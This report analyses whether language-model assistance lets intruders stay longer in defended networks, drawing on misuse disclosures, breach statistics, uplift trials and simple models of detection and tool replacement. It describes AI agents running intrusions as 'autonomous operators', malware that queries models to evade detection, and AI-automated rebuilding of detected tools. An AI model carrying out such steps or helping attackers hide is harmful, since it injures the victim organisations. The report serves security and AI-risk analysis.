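# Does AI model assistance help intruders stay longer inside defended networks?

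## What persistence, dwell time and uplift mean

In computer security, persistence is an intruder's continued access to a network despite restarts, password changes and attempts to remove the intruder. Keeping that access takes knowledge and labour, and intruders can now get some of both from language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model may answer an intruder's questions or carry out steps of the break-in itself. The question is whether that help keeps intruders inside defended networks longer than publicly available knowledge and tools would. This is narrower than asking whether AI helps hackers, because models could make break-ins cheaper, quicker and more common without changing how long intruders stay.

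How long intruders want to stay inside a network depends on what they are after. A spy wants to stay as long as possible, because a ministry or a defence contractor keeps producing secrets. A data thief needs enough time to find the valuable files and copy them out, and after that each further day mostly adds risk. A ransomware gang, which locks up a victim's systems and demands payment, needs time to reach the systems whose loss would hurt most. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the yearly summary of cases from Google's incident-response firm, describes gangs that hunt for backups first, so that the victim cannot restore everything and refuse to pay. Once the systems are locked, the gang usually has no reason to hide. In 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, writes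 that criminal groups optimise for immediate impact and espionage groups for "extreme persistence".

Dwell time, the usual measure of how long intruders stay, is the number of days between the start of an intrusion and its detection. Mandiant's global median for 2025 was 14 days. When a gang announces itself, dwell time depends partly on when the gang chose to strike, so a short dwell time does not necessarily mean that the defenders were quick.

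### An intrusion from first access to last trace

Intrusions vary a good deal, but many pass through the same few stages, and a defender can see different things at each.

An intruder gets in by exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing machine, using a stolen password or persuading an employee to help. The defender then relies mainly on endpoint detection software, which runs on laptops and servers, watches what programs do and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Firewalls, routers and the gateways that remote workers connect through generally cannot run this software, and neither can many hypervisors, the programs that run several virtual servers on one physical machine. According to Kutscher, espionage groups deliberately target such network devices.

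After getting into a network, an intruder tries to keep that access. A defender may notice a new account or changed setting that nobody in IT remembers making, but only if someone compares the machine with its expected configuration.

Intruders rarely land on the machine they want, so they next move from one compromised machine or account to others in the same network. This is called lateral movement, and the time an intruder takes to make the first such move is the breakout time. Lateral movement produces login records and connections between machines that do not normally communicate. But an intruder who uses genuine accounts and the network's own administrative tools looks much like an administrator, so software has less to flag and detection depends more on a person who knows what is normal for that network.

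Intruders can use defence evasion, which covers anything they do to avoid being noticed or blocked by security tools, at all of these stages. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the standard catalogue of intruder behaviour, listed it as a single tactic until April 2026, when it split the tactic into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" (*Updates*, 2026). *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, a guide to the change by the vendor D3 Security, describes Stealth as hiding malicious activity within legitimate behaviour and Defense Impairment as disabling or degrading security controls. Successful hiding gives defenders no signal, but a disabled sensor suddenly stops reporting, and Mandiant advises organisations to treat an unexpected stop in logging as an alarm.

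Stealing data means moving it out of the network, so a defender who monitors traffic at the border has a chance of noticing, though a smaller one than it might seem. In some cases Mandiant has worked on, attackers did nearly everything, including the theft, from network equipment and never touched the well-monitored workstations and servers.

The last technique is anti-forensics, the removal or falsification of the traces that investigators would use to reconstruct what happened. A victim that cannot show which files were stolen may have to assume the worst and disclose it to customers. Logs copied to a separate place survive this, but only for as long as the organisation keeps them. Mandiant gives 90 days as the standard period. Its cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that gives intruders a hidden way back in, averaged 393 days of dwell time. At those figures, the logs for roughly the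 first ten months of the stay, including the record of how the intruder got in, would have expired by the time investigators looked for them.

This evidence is useful only if someone acts on it. Across all of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves 52% of the time. An outside party told them in 34% of cases, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%.

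### Staying inside, and trying again

Writers on AI and hacking use "persistence" in two senses, often without saying which. MITRE's *Persistence* entry uses the technical sense, which covers techniques for keeping access to systems across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. The everyday sense is an attacker's willingness to keep trying after repeated failures.

People confused the two meanings of persistence before language models existed. The US standards institute NIST has a glossary entry for the "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a well-resourced, long-term adversary. Under NIST's definition, such an adversary establishes and extends a presence inside the target's systems, and also pursues its aims "repeatedly over an extended period of time". These two kinds of persistence tend to go together for a state intelligence service, but they may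 well not for an AI system.

Recent writing on AI has the same ambiguity. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consultancy Booz Allen, lists persistence with speed, scale and precision among the things AI increases in an attack, and the word could have either sense there. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) warn companies of "increased attacker persistence" from people who misuse AI. They probably mean the everyday sense, because their trial at the research organisation RAND measured whether participants could complete hacking challenges, not how long anyone stayed in a network.

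A tireless attacker may get into more networks but will not necessarily stay longer in any of them. There is some reason to expect shorter stays, because each further attempt on a monitored network gives somebody another chance to notice. This report therefore uses "persistence" only in its technical sense, rather than to mean tirelessness.

Persistence also differs from dwell time, which ends at detection. It is about whether access survives the defender's response. In September 2025 hackers broke into a US government agency through its Cisco firewall. According to The Record's *CISA: US agency breached through Cisco vulnerability*, the malware they left behind let them return to the device in March 2026 without using the original flaws again. Cisco had released patches in September, but CyberScoop reported that these did not remove intruders already on a device. Continuous network monitoring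 turned up suspicious connections, which led to the discovery.

An intruder whom defenders spot on day three but who is back on day 180 has a short dwell time and strong persistence. An intruder who sits unnoticed for a year on a forgotten server, but whom a single restart would have removed, has a very long dwell time and hardly any persistence. A model could plausibly help with one of these and be useless for the other, so a finding about one does not establish the same for the other.

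### Hardened networks and defended networks

A hardened network is one whose known weaknesses have been removed. A defended network has working monitoring and a person or machine that responds to alerts. A network can be one without the other. If a small firm has fully patched servers but nobody reads the logs, its network is hardened but undefended. A hospital with old equipment and a good night shift in its security centre has a defended network that isn't hardened.

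The difference matters because most tests of AI hacking ability use networks without defenders. The simplest kind is the capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), in which the model must retrieve a hidden string from a target system. More elaborate tests use a cyber range, which is a simulated network for practising attack and defence. One of the ranges in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. An attack that long seriously tests whether a model can find its way through a network, but it tests whether the model can stay unnoticed only if defenders are watching.

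Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), also at RAND, similarly argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that models are close to exhausting what CTFs and "passive vulnerable systems" can measure, and that evaluations should include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They add that such tests cost far more to build and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. A bigger budget does not solve the second problem, because "undetected for a week" means little without knowing who was looking and what tools they had.

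### Public tradecraft and uplift

Public tradecraft is the intrusion knowledge and tools that anyone can find without a language model, and there was plenty of it before language models existed. The best organised source is ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of intruders' tactics and techniques, which MITRE (2026) describes as grounded in real-world observations. In October 2026, the part on corporate networks listed 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 178 known groups, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month. Security firms and government agencies also publish detailed reports on individual incidents. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their own networks, have built tools that anyone can download or buy, and criminals use them too. Some criminal gangs' manuals for their own recruits have also leaked.

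Most of it was written for defenders, and reading it is a long way from being able to use it under pressure on a strange network. How long a way is a large part of the disagreement. But public tradecraft does fix the point from which to measure a model's contribution, which goes by the name of uplift:

Uplift = (outcome with a model and public sources) − (outcome with public sources alone)

The outcome can be any measurable result that matters, such as the share of intruders still inside after thirty days or the median number of days before detection. The same person can't break into the same network twice without remembering the first attempt, so researchers usually assign people at random to two groups and compare them. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as measuring how far access to a model shifts human performance relative to a counterfactual,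 meaning what would have happened without that access.

In a hypothetical test, 100 beginners with a chatbot and the open web try to stay on a monitored practice network for a week, and 60 succeed. Another 100 equally unskilled beginners try with only the open web, and 55 succeed. The uplift is the difference between the two success rates, which is 5 percentage points. If only 10 of the second group had succeeded, the uplift would have been 50 points. If 65 had, the beginners with the chatbot would have done worse than those without it. Uplift therefore can't be worked out from the 60% alone, or from a model's score on a benchmark.

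Records of misuse are good evidence of what intruders ask for, but they also lack a second group for comparison. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave risk scores to 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, had banned for malicious cyber activity. They state that the scores rate how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack would succeed.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects definitions of "uplift" and finds that they conflict. RAND researchers have used the word for any gain in human performance from AI, and the UK institute has used it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, means improvement from one model version to the next, which involves no human comparison. "Uplift" also suggests a gain, though the difference can be zero or negative.

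Limiting the comparison group to public sources alone is harder than it looks. Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 people with experience running uplift studies, found that some gave the comparison group a basic internet search and others gave it human experts or alternative software. Results from the two designs are not comparable, even when both are called "uplift". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that some researchers try to restrict the comparison group to the kind of online resources available in 2023, because search engines now include AI answers and AI has written some of the pages they find. Participants can also cheat by opening a chatbot in another window. If models do help, AI use in the comparison group makes the measured uplift too small.

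### Advice and agents

A model can help an intruder as an advisor or as an agent. An advisor answers questions and a person carries out the steps, so that person's typing speed, patience and understanding of the answer limit the result. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it carry out the steps itself, observe the results and decide what to do next. Guru and colleagues draw this distinction in describing an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, in which the attackers used the model "not as an advisor, but as an autonomous operator".

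Results for AI advice do not carry over to AI agents. In RAND's trial of advice, people who had eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025 almost never solved the harder challenges. When Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent, it solved each in under an hour with little guidance. Some of that improvement must come from newer models, since the agent ran on models from 2026, and the comparison cannot separate their effect from that of using an agent. But the difference is still a good reason to distrust any claim about what AI does for intruders that doesn't specify whether it means advice or agents.

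Agents also make uplift harder to calculate. The right comparison is still with the same person using public sources alone, but without an agent a beginner might never have got in, while an expert might have done the same work by hand, more slowly. The expert's uplift may consist entirely of saved labour, which they could use to stay longer, attack more victims or finish early.

People who have studied this lean towards one of three positions. The first is that models add little to persistence, because the knowledge and tools an intruder needs are already public. The second is that models remove limits of skill and labour, so beginners can do what used to take an expert and experts can maintain more intrusions at once. The third is that models make intrusions faster rather than longer, because an intruder who finishes sooner has less need to stay.

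## The view that models add little to what is already public

The argument for this view is that models learn largely from public text, so an intruder who asks one how to stay hidden mostly gets techniques that are already public. Skilled intruders know these techniques, since much of the public material describes things they did themselves, and defenders know them too. If that is right, a chatbot saves an intruder some reading and typing but leaves them no better hidden after a month inside a network.

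The evidence on the longest intrusions fits this view well. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), intruders who stay for more than a year often prefer legitimate credentials to custom malware, and combine them with built-in tools and poorly monitored devices. They have to choose hiding places well and show a lot of restraint, which skilled espionage groups could do before chatbots existed. Intruders' techniques also change slowly. Kutscher's firm noted that the version of ATT&CK MITRE released in October 2025 added few new techniques.

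Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) provide independent evidence from cybercriminals in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, which draws on more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels over more than 15 years. They found that AI was mostly replacing code pasting, error checking and cheat sheets, mostly for people who already had the skills. Beginners got little out of AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts already in circulation. The researchers also think that others have overstated the role of chatbots as hacking instructors, because newcomers value the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge. However, the study leaves out state groups and serious organised crime, so it provides little evidence about the spies who most want to stay inside networks for a long time.

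### From February 2024 to 2026

On 14 February 2024, OpenAI announced that it had closed accounts belonging to five state-affiliated hacking groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) lists fairly mundane uses: looking up open-source information, translating, finding coding errors and running basic coding tasks. The view's best-known phrase comes from the same report, which describes GPT-4, then the company's leading model, as offering "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond what public tools without AI could already do.

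That phrase came from earlier tests of GPT-4 that OpenAI had run with outside security experts. OpenAI judged that the five groups' behaviour was consistent with those results, but the groups' chats could hardly have established the finding, since they offered no comparison with work done without the model. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in finding that its product added little.

Microsoft investigated the same groups with OpenAI and reached a similar conclusion. Its *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes attackers using AI as "another productivity tool" and reports no particularly novel techniques. Some requests did concern staying inside a network. The Iranian group asked how an attacker might avoid detection on a compromised machine, and one of the Chinese groups asked about concealment within operating systems. So intruders were interested in this kind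 of help from early on, whether or not the answers were useful.

OpenAI's position had barely changed by October 2025. IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company expected more attackers to use its models for malicious code, but saw no evidence that the models were giving them novel offensive capabilities. Evidence from a single provider is limited because the company sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the report IT Brew covered, notes that attackers increasingly appeared to be using several companies' models.

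Google's assessments changed more. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that adversaries had gone beyond productivity gains and were deploying new AI-enabled malware in live operations, including tools that change their behaviour while running. The February edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), went back to describing productivity gains in its account of the last quarter of 2025. By May, the group described a transition to the "industrial-scale application" of generative models.

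One of the May findings doesn't fit this view. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first time the company caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so a model that helps to produce one does more than repeat public techniques. But the case concerns getting into networks. An intruder who enters through an unknown flaw still has to avoid notice afterwards, and may do so with ordinary methods.

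The malware that changes its behaviour is more directly relevant to persistence because it is designed to avoid detection. Kutscher names two malware families that query a language model while running to help them do this. But he does not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI", and he attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

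That judgement deserves weight because it draws on more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's investigations. But Kutscher is explaining why intrusions succeeded, not how long the intruders stayed. A human failure also doesn't rule out help from AI, since a model could have helped the intruder find a badly configured server. And investigators work mainly from traces on the victim's systems. If an intruder took advice from a chatbot and then typed the commands by hand, those traces may not show that a chatbot was involved.

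### What Verizon counted

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which pools data from almost a hundred contributors, contains the best attempt to count how much of this is new. Anthropic supplied data on 793 threat actors who misused its models between March 2025 and February 2026, and matched the actors' activity to ATT&CK techniques. (Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts draws on largely the same data.) The median actor had sought AI help with about 15 techniques, and a few with 40 or 50.

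Verizon then measured how unusual the techniques were. ATT&CK lists the techniques used by known malicious programs and hacking tools, so Verizon counted how many of these programs already used each technique in Anthropic's data. The median was 55. Verizon classed a technique as rare if ATT&CK listed at most one program that used it, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations met that test.

Disguising files and cleaning up forensic traces were among the techniques with the most existing programs. Verizon thinks attackers were outsourcing these basic tasks to the model. This is the most useful detail in the analysis for persistence, because these are among the tasks that an intruder trying to stay in a network would most want help with.

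The 2.5% is a share of 9,897 observations, not of actors, and each observation is a technique that appeared in a case of misuse. Rare techniques account for at most 247 of these observations. The number of actors who sought help with one could therefore be anywhere from a few to nearly a third of the 793. The figure also doesn't measure success, because a technique counts if an actor sought help with it, even if nothing came of it.

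A rare technique isn't necessarily new, as Verizon points out. Anthropic sorted everything into ATT&CK's existing categories, so a method nobody had seen before would have had no category of its own. ATT&CK also records individual techniques better than it records how attackers combine them, and the most dangerous actor in Guru and colleagues' study stood out for how it combined techniques.

The small rare group may matter more for persistence than its size suggests. One of the two examples Verizon singles out involves the firmware that starts a computer before its operating system loads. Malware in firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system, which makes it among the most persistent kinds. However, an intruder who asks a chatbot for help still has much to do before having a working implant.

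Verizon also looked for signs of AI in its records of actual breaches, with mixed results. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, but it was the starting point of 16% of breaches, the same as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing any more successful against organisations. Exploiting software flaws made up another 32% of the AI-assisted entry techniques, and the share of breaches that began this way rose from 20% to 31%, which Verizon calls concerning. But the median organisation also had almost 50% more critical flaws to patch than in the previous year, which could explain much of the rise without AI. Both comparisons are about entry, so they are at best indirect evidence about what happens afterwards.

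Verizon concludes that AI's main effect for now is to automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect, but it adds that this assessment might be obsolete by the time of publication. That warning was fair, because the report came out on 19 May 2026, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), while its data on AI misuse stopped in February and its breach data in October 2025. In April, new models had shown results in finding and exploiting software flaws that, as Verizon put it, had leading experts on the edges of their seats. The figures describe well what misusers of one company's models were asking for in 2025 and early 2026, but they are a weaker guide to what intruders can get from models at the end of 2026.

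### Whether old techniques can still buy time

Even if Verizon's finding still holds and nearly everything intruders get from models is already known, getting it from a model could still help them. People pay tax advisers, whose knowledge is all in published law, because finding the right rule takes time and beginners get it wrong. A model could likewise save an intruder a week's work or a year's training. Verizon accepts this, and writes that AI "raises the tide for all attackers" even though the techniques are familiar.

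It is uncertain how much model assistance helps people without training. Hughes and colleagues found little sign on the forums that it does, and beginners in RAND's trial of advice had little success on the harder challenges, but neither study was about staying inside a network.

People who hold the view can grant that models save time and still reply that speed doesn't make an intruder harder to notice. If defenders can detect a technique, they can detect it when an intruder carries it out quickly. A simple calculation shows why this is a serious reply. Let p be the chance that defenders notice any one action, and n the number of actions an intruder takes. If the actions are independent of each other, then:

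Chance of remaining unnoticed = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each action has a 2% chance of being noticed, an intruder who takes 50 actions has about a 36% chance of remaining unnoticed. The calculation does not include speed, so the result is the same whether the actions take a month or an afternoon. In practice, defenders take time to respond, so a fast intruder may finish before anyone acts, but finishing early does not lengthen the stay. To help an intruder stay, a model has to reduce the number of actions or make each one harder to notice. If it cut the chance of being noticed to 1% per action, the chance of remaining unnoticed after 50 actions would rise to about 60%.

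The reply therefore depends on models leaving p and n roughly unchanged, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. One is that a technique can be thoroughly documented and still be hard to detect. In 2025, for the fifth year running, the technique Mandiant saw most often was the use of command lines and scripting tools, which are built into most systems. Mandiant attributes its popularity partly to the lower chance of detection, and gives the same reason for the steady popularity of removing traces. If publication were enough to make a technique detectable, intruders would presumably have given up both by now.

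This point undermines the claim that familiar techniques are safe for defenders, but it also shows that intruders were getting away with them long before a model could have advised anyone. A model's contribution depends on whether it lets more people use these techniques well, or lets the same people make fewer mistakes. A beginner who knows about a quiet method may still use it clumsily, and good advice at the right moment could plausibly reduce p for that person while doing nothing for an expert.

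Another reason to doubt this view is that some security tools recognise particular malicious files, and may miss a newly written program that does exactly what an old one did. A model that easily produces such programs would make each action harder to notice on a network with those tools. This wouldn't add to Verizon's count of rare techniques, because the technique would be the same. Mandiant already considers this kind of detection insufficient by itself and recommends watching for unusual behaviour instead. New code should help an intruder much less against defenders who do that, since the behaviour hasn't changed.

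The view is strongest for a skilled espionage group, which has little to learn from public tradecraft and already writes or buys its own tools. It is weaker for a moderately skilled intruder in a network that relies on recognising known files. Neither Verizon's count of techniques nor Mandiant's judgement about the causes of breaches can show how much difference a model makes, because neither measures how often defenders notice the same intruder with and without one.

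## The view that models remove limits of skill and labour

People who hold this view accept that the techniques for staying hidden are public. They argue that a shortage of skilled labour kept most intruders from staying in networks for long, and that models supply that labour. Anyone can read about how an espionage group stayed hidden for a year, but few people could do the same, and those few have limited time.

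Staying in a network takes a lot of work. Intruders have to learn what is normal there, notice when an administrator closes off a route, replace access they are about to lose, and read the data they collect. A state intelligence service can put a team on this for months. A lone criminal with ten victims has to neglect most of them, and may lose a network for lack of time to maintain access. An AI agent that did the routine upkeep could lengthen that criminal's stays using only techniques already in ATT&CK.

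Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that human labour and the work of developing exploits limit the number of cyberattacks in general, because there are far more vulnerable companies than trained attackers. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. Trained attackers are scarce partly because software companies pay well for many of the same skills. They conclude that many badly protected firms have escaped attack because they weren't worth a skilled person's time, and that AI will change this by making each attack cheaper.

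This argument is about the number of attacks and doesn't by itself show that intruders will stay longer. A firm that is slow to install updates may well have nobody reading its logs either. If models let intruders attack more of these firms, the average stay across all victims could rise without any intruder getting better at hiding, because the new victims are the least likely to notice. That would be bad for those firms, but models wouldn't have helped an intruder stay longer in any particular network.

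Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind had made a similar argument a few months earlier in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They saw the main danger as "cost collapse", in which AI makes slow, expensive or difficult stages of an attack much faster, cheaper or easier. They thought existing tests paid too little attention to evasion and persistence. The model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved only 11 of their 50 challenges. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at operational security, which includes avoiding discovery, compared with about 6% of attempts at exploiting flaws. That model is long out of date and the challenges were short exercises, but the result is a reason not to assume that hiding is the part of an intrusion where models help least.

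### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) presents the strongest version of this view. The report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic writes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. It cites a political hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator, all of whom ran campaigns against many victims. The company judges that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators only a year earlier.

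Anthropic agrees with Verizon that the attacks are familiar, starting with things like stolen passwords, phishing and devices that nobody had updated. Verizon takes some comfort from this, but Anthropic stresses that the economics have changed, because victims who weren't worth the trouble become worth attacking if an attack costs less and the possible payoff stays the same.

Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth. It cites breaches that intruders completed in two to three hours as examples of speed, and individuals who handled dozens of victims in parallel as examples of scale. Depth seems to mean how far into a victim's systems and data an intruder can get. None of these measures how long an intruder stays, and an intruder could do well on all three in one afternoon. Depth is the most closely related to persistence, because an intruder who has reached more of a network is probably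 harder to remove.

The comparison with a year earlier is also an expert estimate, with no control group of similar intruders working without AI. And Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, which it says are not typical misuse. These cases are good evidence that a lone operator can now run a large campaign, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many operators could do so.

The cases support the claim about labour better than the claim about skill. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them, and in several of the most serious compromises a person directed every step. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates, but they were studying computer and communication engineering and one had interned at a security company, so they are not a clear example of AI replacing expertise. Guru and colleagues, also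 at Anthropic, concluded from their 832 banned accounts that the line between low- and high-risk actors was "no longer technical skill but orchestration". Organising a team of agents is also a skill, though perhaps one that more people have or can quickly learn.

Hughes and colleagues found little benefit to beginners on criminal forums, while Anthropic found individuals doing the work of teams. The findings may differ because the forum study describes ordinary users, many of whom use chatbots and coding tools, while Anthropic's cases were selected from the most capable users of agents. In RAND's test of agents, Claude Code needed little guidance to solve hard challenges, which suggests that the gap between these groups could shrink.

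### The British warning of November 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has moved towards this view. In 2024 it thought that sophisticated uses of AI in cyber operations would very probably remain restricted to attackers with resources such as good training data. A year later it expected AI-enabled tools to enable a wider range of states and other groups to break into networks.

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC described this happening in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post by three of its staff. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, and organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out the steps of an attack. Its makers originally intended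 it for red teaming, in which security staff test an organisation by attacking it with permission.

The post partly supports both views covered so far. According to its central passage, quoted in Whitehouse (2026), *CTO at NCSC Summary*, none of the weaknesses were new, and the agents' tools gave attackers no capability they would not typically have had. The change was in "how quickly and persistently" attackers could work, and at low cost. Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, has been more careful than Anthropic in his claims about the skill attackers need. In an earlier post that The Record covered, he linked the growing risk of attackers finding and exploiting flaws at scale to AI use by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals".

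"Persistently" here means trying again and again. The incidents in the passage Whitehouse quotes involved automated attempts on one internet-facing service after another, and the post ends by warning of an attacker who "never gets tired of asking". Some attempts succeeded and gave the attackers a foothold from which agents or people could continue. But the NCSC's warning is mainly about getting into networks rather than staying in them.

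There is also some evidence that an agent's tirelessness could shorten an intruder's stay. Martin reports that the NCSC considers the frameworks noisy and therefore easy to detect, although it warns that future ones may put more emphasis on stealth. Intruders tend to take more actions when each one requires little effort. In the earlier calculation, an intruder who took 50 actions had about a 36% chance of remaining unnoticed. At the same risk per action, an agent that takes 200 because it checks everything has about a 2% chance. The extra labour therefore helps an intruder stay only if it is used for the right actions, and restraining an agent may itself take some skill.

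### The cost of replacing a discovered tool

For a well-funded espionage group, detection has often been a setback rather than the end of its success. Anthropic describes the traditional cycle, in which a group builds tools that security products don't recognise, uses them until defenders learn to block them, and then has to build new ones. Good detection therefore takes up the group's time and money even when it doesn't drive the group out.

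If an intruder uses a model to automate the rebuilding, as Anthropic reports one Russian espionage group did, each detection sets the intruder back less. This replacement-cost argument is the most direct reason to think that automating labour could help intruders persist. It applies even if the model invents no new techniques and doesn't make the intruder harder to notice.

Let U be the average number of days that a tool works before defenders detect and block it, and R the number of days the intruder needs to replace it. Then:

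Share of time with a working tool = U ÷ (U + R)

In an example with invented numbers, a tool stays undetected for 30 days on average. If replacing it takes 20 days, the intruder has a working tool for 30 days out of every 50, or 60% of the time. If replacing it takes one day, the intruder has a working tool for 30 days out of every 31, or 97% of the time.

That large gain comes entirely from shorter gaps. Each undetected spell still lasts 30 days on average. Dwell time hasn't changed, because it ends at the first detection. Defenders also detect the intruder more often, about 12 times a year, up from 7, because the intruder spends less time without a tool for them to find.

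Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", who must now keep producing new detections. It says more cautiously that intruders can, "at least in theory", replace their tools faster than defenders can respond.

In practice, R includes more than writing a program. Splunk's *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security*, a blog post from a company that sells monitoring software, argues that most exposed infrastructure, such as the servers that intruders use to run an operation, will still need human attention to replace and check. A replacement also has to work. *APT36*, an investigation by Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues for the security firm Bitdefender, describes a Pakistan-based group that used AI to produce new malware daily, much of it poor. One program for stealing browser passwords could not send them anywhere because its developers had left a placeholder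 in place of the destination address. The group kept its older, more reliable tools as a fallback. Better models will presumably make fewer such mistakes, so this limit on R is likely to weaken.

### Whether a new tool is enough

The 97% figure depends on each new tool getting a new 30-day period. As with any newly written program, this happens only when defenders rely on recognising known tools.

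Security teams often use the Pyramid of Pain, a diagram that David Bianco created in 2013 to rank the things defenders can detect by how hard they are for an attacker to change. The digital fingerprints of particular files are at the bottom, and the attacker's tools are near the top (Virtualization Review, *Pyramid of Pain and AI*, 2026). The attacker's behaviour is at the very top, because changing it means changing how the whole operation works. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024), a guide from a MITRE research centre, concludes that detection higher up the pyramid makes the attacker's work harder.

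Suppose defenders have learned to recognise the intruder's behaviour, so that each new tool lasts 5 days instead of 30. If the intruder takes a day to replace each one, they have a working tool 83% of the time, but the defenders catch them about once every six days, or 61 times a year. Most organisations would find out how the intruder kept coming back before the year was over.

Defenders can't always see an intruder's behaviour, though. Virtualization Review points out that endpoint software detects little of what happens inside a web browser, so an attack on a company's online accounts can look like an ordinary session. The argument about the effort of replacing tools doesn't apply well there either, because an intruder with a stolen account may have no special tool for defenders to recognise. Bitdefender's research indicates that up to 84% of attacks use legitimate tools already on the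 victim's systems. An intruder who relied only on those tools would have little to rebuild, with or without a model.

The argument also assumes that the intruder can still reach the network when the replacement tool is ready. Schipor and colleagues found that most of the identified victims had several of the group's malicious programs running at once, each communicating by a different route, so the group could lose one and keep its access through another. AI assistance in producing these programs probably did help the group stay inside the networks, since even mediocre programs can serve as spares, but the group still carried out the hacking manually.

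The benefit of quick replacement depends on what defenders do after each detection. Suppose each detection has a 25% chance of leading them to find and remove all of the intruder's access. The intruder then gets an average of four 30-day spells, or 120 working days. The spells and the gaps between them cover 180 days if replacement takes 20 days, and 123 if it takes one. In this example, faster replacement gives the intruder no additional working days, and defenders remove the intruder sooner.

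Quick replacement lengthens the stay only if it reduces the chance of removal, which it might do by letting the intruder establish access elsewhere while the defenders are still investigating. If the chance of removal fell to 10% per spell, the average stay would rise to ten spells, or 300 working days. That outcome is more likely if the security team deletes one malicious program and closes the case than if it traces every account and device the intruder touched.

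## The view that models make intrusions faster, not longer

People who think that models make intrusions faster, not longer, argue that saving an intruder time helps them stay only if they want to, and many would rather finish and leave. In their view, models mainly shorten the work, while the length of a stay depends on what the intruder came for and whether defenders can see the part of the network where the intruder is hiding.

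Suppose that an intruder leaves as soon as the job is done. Let W be the number of days the job takes, and D the number of days defenders would need to find and remove the intruder. Then:

Length of stay = the smaller of W and D

Suppose a data thief needs five days to finish the job and defenders need eight to find and remove an intruder. The thief stays for five days, and if AI cuts the work to one day, the stay also falls to one day. A spy's job has no natural end, so a spy stays for the full eight days however quickly the work goes, unless AI also makes intruders harder to find or remove.

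Mandiant's cases from 2025 fit this split between hurried criminals and patient spies (whose median stay was 122 days), and Kutscher groups malicious insiders with the spies. The British security company Sophos noticed something similar before AI agents could do much. It wrote in *It Takes Less Than a Day for Attackers to Reach Active Directory* (2023) that ransomware gangs had sped up as defenders improved, while other intruders' stays had levelled off, and that attackers "tend to linger" when time isn't pressing. Computer Weekly reported that another firm, Secureworks, thought ransomware gangs were striking sooner, often within a day, to lower their chance of detection.

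### How fast intruders now work

The best-known measure of speed is the average breakout time of criminal intruders, published by the American security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. The 2024 average below is calculated from the company's statement that intruders were 65% faster in 2025. The other earlier averages come from CrowdStrike's figures in 2022 and from CrowdStrike (2024).

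| Year | Average breakout time | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes | – |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | −14% |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | −26% |
| 2024 | about 48 minutes | −23% |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | −39% |

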